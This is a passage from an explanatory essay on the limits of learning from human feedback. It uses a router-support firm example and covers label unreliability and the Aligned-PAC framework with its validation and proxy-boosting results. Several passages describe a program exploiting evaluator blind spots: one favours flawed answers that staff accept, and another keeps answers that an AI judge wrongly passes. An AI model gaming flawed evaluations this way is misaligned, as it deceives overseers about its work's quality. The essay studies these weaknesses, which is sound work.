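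Selection can make such answers more common. Suppose staff accept 20% of the model's responses, and a tenth of those have the hidden flaw. The reference policy writes a flawed answer 2% of the time, but a program that picks evenly among accepted answers returns a flawed one about 10% of the time. The theorem doesn't limit which accepted answer the program picks, so the program could favour the flawed ones. It could then return a flawed answer whenever the slate contains one, which happens for 26% of slates of 15 and 95% of slates of 150.

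*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that do alignment research. It focuses on tasks that have no clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are mostly ones they miss, and collecting more labels from the same reviewers doesn't help with these.

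A defender of the guarantee can reply that the theorem allows labels from any source. The firm could have an engineer try each answer on a real router instead of reading it. Bowkis and colleagues name two options for when nobody can judge a whole response. Developers can train on tasks that people can judge and rely on generalisation to the rest, or break a hard judgement into parts that people can check. Neither is a settled solution, because nobody can directly measure success on the tasks that people can't judge, and mistakes in the separate parts may be correlated. The reply is convincing for routers, where a test exposes the flaw, but much less so for research whose mistakes might stay hidden until after deployment.

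### How reliable labels are on hard tasks

People almost always agree when they check objective facts. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, the criteria are mostly computed values, required fields and formatting rules, and human raters gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 99.8% of the time.

Experts agree much less about the overall quality of a piece of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) asked professionals to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. If each expert made a two-way choice and their errors were independent, each would be right about 82% of the time.

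Acceptance sets, the labels that Hanneke and colleagues assume, are also hard to agree on. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark that tests when an assistant should apply a user's remembered preferences, annotators marked every acceptable reply in 400 situations and chose exactly the same set in 62%. Even if two of the firm's staff agreed on 97% of single responses, with independent disagreements, they would choose identical acceptance sets for only 63% of slates of 15.

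Preference data used for training has similar problems. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human comparisons, are noisy, though this isn't a count of confirmed mistakes. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave scores at least 15 points apart for more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had rated. Some of those differences may be justified, since the prompts weren't identical.

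High agreement doesn't establish accuracy either. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) observes that annotation teams often treat agreement as a substitute for truth, and warns that agreement may not be meaningful for preference judgements. If all of the firm's staff overlook the firewall, they agree completely. Planting errors tests accuracy more directly. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained deliberate errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

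Errors can also run mostly in one direction, which averaging doesn't fix. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared an AI judge with human labels on simulated customer-service tasks. The judge passed 39.9% of the attempts that people had failed, but failed only 1.8% of those that people had passed. Suppose the firm took its labels from a judge that had these error rates and always gave the same verdict on the same response. If one response in five were good, 62% of the responses the judge accepted would be bad. A program that picked uniformly at random from the accepted responses would always satisfy the judge but be wrong on 62% of questions.

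Experts may also disagree about what a good response is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists rated the responses on eight five-point scales after a 90-minute calibration session. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The psychiatrists differed most on responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

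One scale measured how clearly a response set out the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave high marks only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and gave 92% of responses a 2. Another was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second gave a response a 4, the first gave it a 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither standard. Comparing pairs of responses removes differences caused only by one rater being stricter overall, but it wouldn't resolve this one, because the first psychiatrist would call about 85% of random pairs a tie.

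The firm can restore a single rule by training on one expert's labels. The theorem then applies to that expert's standard, and the firm has to justify its choice of expert on other grounds.

### A standard outside the reward class

Suppose the firm uses the class with two features, repair steps and politeness, but customers also care whether following an answer voids their warranty. Two answers can then have the same features but differ in quality, and no choice of weights will give them different scores. If the most thorough answers tend to void the warranty, the program may keep choosing them no matter how many judgements the firm buys.

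This premise is the easiest to defend, because the firm can check its consequences. Staff can judge the finished program's single response to each of 1,000 fresh questions. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error rate is then at most five percentage points above the observed rate, with 99% confidence. Like the test of a supplied reward model, this check requires no assumption about R, and it takes far fewer judgements than the tournament's guarantee. If R is wrong, the firm wastes its training effort but learns of the failure before customers do. But the check works only if staff judge correctly and the fresh questions resemble future ones.

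### A new kind of request

Suppose the firm starts selling smart locks, and people ask how to open one without its code. When a customer has forgotten a router password, the best answer explains how to get back in. The same kind of answer about a lock could help a burglar. The firm's judged slates contain no questions about locks, so reward functions that differ only on locks fit the data equally well.

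Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a similar example from image recognition. A cow detector trained on pictures of cows in grassy fields may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. More test pictures from grassy fields wouldn't expose the problem.

Questions of a new kind raise the limit on the error rate by at most their share of all questions, as prompts without coverage do. If 2% of questions are about locks, a limit of 10% rises to at most 12%, even if the program gets every lock question wrong.

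In defence of the premise, many changes only affect how common familiar questions are. If the error rate is at most ε on the training distribution, and no kind of question becomes more than w times as common, the new error rate is at most wε. For example, if refund questions become three times as common, the error rate can at most triple. The firm can also label a fresh sample whenever its questions change.

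This defence fails against people who deliberately look for mistakes. If the program always fails on 1% of prompts, someone who tries 100 random prompts has a 63% chance of finding at least one that fails. They can then send that prompt as often as they like, so no fixed w limits the change.

### Rare failures on dangerous prompts

Suppose one question in 1,000 is about a burning smell from a device. Mishandling all of these questions would add only 0.1 percentage points to the program's error rate. To guarantee an error rate of at most 10% on them through the overall error rate alone, the firm would have to set ε to 0.0001. The slate length would then rise to 50, and the number of judged pairs that the theory guarantees is enough would rise from 148,000 to about 1.7 billion.

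A defender would apply the theorem to these reports separately. If the firm can recognise and collect them, they form their own prompt distribution, and 148,000 pairs are enough for 10% errors on that distribution, provided coverage holds there too. This works only for dangers the firm has thought of. It also requires reliable labels, which the psychiatrists' ratings suggest may be hardest to obtain where mistakes do the most harm.

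### Learning from many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe the same problem in self-driving cars. A model trained to imitate human drivers can improve its average score by predicting more precisely where people drive on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Their framework, Aligned-PAC, replaces the single objective with a distribution over requirements. Each requirement has its own data, a loss between 0 and 1, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. For the firm, three requirements might be:

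| Data | What counts as a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary router questions | The answer doesn't solve the problem | 10% |
| Router questions that a reset would solve | The answer leaves the firewall off | 1% |
| Reports of a burning smell | The answer doesn't tell the customer to unplug the device | 1% |

The aim is a model h that minimises

the probability that a randomly drawn requirement has average loss above τ.

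Once a model meets a requirement, doing better on it adds no value, so better answers about routers can't make up for failures on questions about burning smells. The framework addresses the first premise by replacing the single label "good" with many narrower criteria. It also lets developers hold some requirements out of training, then test whether the model meets them anyway.

A learner samples requirements and can draw examples from the data of each. The proxy complexity is the number of requirements it must sample to do well on the whole distribution of requirements. (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call each requirement a proxy.) If there are only 1,000 candidate models and the learner has each one's exact average loss on every sampled requirement, 530 requirements are enough to estimate every model's violation rate to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave the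 proxy complexity of learning realistic models as the main open question.

In Aligned-PAC, the learner observes numerical losses and returns a model. The framework has no reference policy and uses no comparisons, so γ-coverage and slates don't arise. Its methods for checking a finished model still apply to a selector trained by the tournament method, if each example is a question with its slate.

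### Checking a finished model

To measure how far success on the training requirements carries over, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use squared violations. A requirement contributes 0 if the model meets it, and otherwise the square of the amount by which the average loss exceeds τ. The misalignment gap is

(average squared violation over all requirements) − (average over the training requirements).

A small gap is reassuring only if the second average is also small, because a model that violates every requirement equally has a gap of zero.

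The simplest way to estimate the gap is to sample N fresh requirements and N of the training requirements, test the model on k new examples for each, and subtract one average from the other. Their validation theorem shows that the estimate is within ε of the true gap, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

N ≥ 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² and k ≥ 1/ε.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this means 3,506 fresh requirements and 10 examples per requirement, or 70,120 examples in total. The model's complexity doesn't matter, as in the firm's own check on fresh questions.

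However, an accuracy of 0.1 is coarse for a squared quantity. A model that meets all its training requirements but exceeds every other threshold by 0.3 has a gap of only about 0.09, so this estimate can't reliably distinguish it from a model with no gap. Estimating the gap to within 0.01 takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

The number of examples grows like 1/ε³ because testing each requirement on only a few examples biases the estimated squared violation upward. Suppose a requirement allows failure half the time, and a model fails exactly that often. The true violation is 0, but with 10 examples the estimated squared violation averages 0.0125, because the observed failure rate sometimes exceeds the threshold by chance. Testing more requirements of this kind doesn't remove the bias.

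A second estimator, the multilevel method, reduces the bias with fewer examples. It tests many requirements on a single example each. It then tests fewer requirements on 2, 4, 8 and more examples each, and measures how much the squared violation changes when it uses all of a requirement's examples instead of half. These changes shrink quickly as the number of examples grows, so the method needs to test only a few requirements on many examples. The total number of examples grows like 1/ε², and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can improve on this rate in general.

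With the constants in the proof, though, the multilevel method uses fewer examples only when ε is below about 0.0015. The table compares the two estimators with a third procedure, which accepts a model only if it passes a test on every sampled requirement. All three rows are for 95% confidence.

| Procedure | What it establishes | Fresh requirements | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal number of examples per requirement | The gap to within 0.1 | 3,506 | 70,120 |
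| Multilevel | The gap to within 0.1 | About 1 million | About 4 million |
| Pass every test | The model exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10% of requirements | 60 | 2,100 |

The third procedure is the most practical, but a single unlucky test may cause it to reject a model that only just meets its thresholds. A margin of 0.1 is also too loose for the burning-smell requirement, since it would allow an 11% failure rate where the threshold is 1%. Reducing the margin to 0.01 raises the number of examples needed to about 208,000.

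### Training on many requirements

Minimising the average loss over all requirements doesn't work, because success on easy requirements can hide failure on hard ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua instead propose proxy-boosting, which starts with equal weights on the training requirements and repeats three steps:

1. Train a model to minimise the weighted average loss.
2. Test it on at least one fresh example from each requirement.
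3. Increase the relative weight of requirements whose loss was high compared with their threshold.

Each time it is used, the final policy picks one of the trained models at random. With high probability, the policy's average loss is below the threshold on every training requirement.

This result assumes that some single model meets almost every requirement with room to spare, an amount called the margin. It also assumes that training comes close enough to the best weighted average loss, whatever the weights are. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't claim that standard training always gets this close.

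Even with perfect training, the number of rounds proven to be enough is about 24,000 for 100 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and each round trains a model. If one requirement allows only a 1% failure rate, the margin can't exceed 0.01, because a failure rate can't be negative. At a margin of 0.01, the number of rounds rises to about 2.4 million. The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training, and individual models in the final mixture may violate some of them.

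### Choosing the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that someone must still choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want. All their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution. A long list of near-duplicates may leave out something important, and the probability given to each requirement determines how much it counts. If the model may violate 10% of requirements, it could violate the burning-smell requirement unless that requirement's probability is more than 10%. The firm can avoid this by testing that requirement separately, as it can with dangerous prompts in the original problem.

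They suggest that an AI agent could propose requirements and look for missing ones by studying how candidate models fail, but warn that the agent may share blind spots with the model it tests. If neither the agent nor the firm's staff proposes a requirement about firewalls, a model that turns them off can pass every test.
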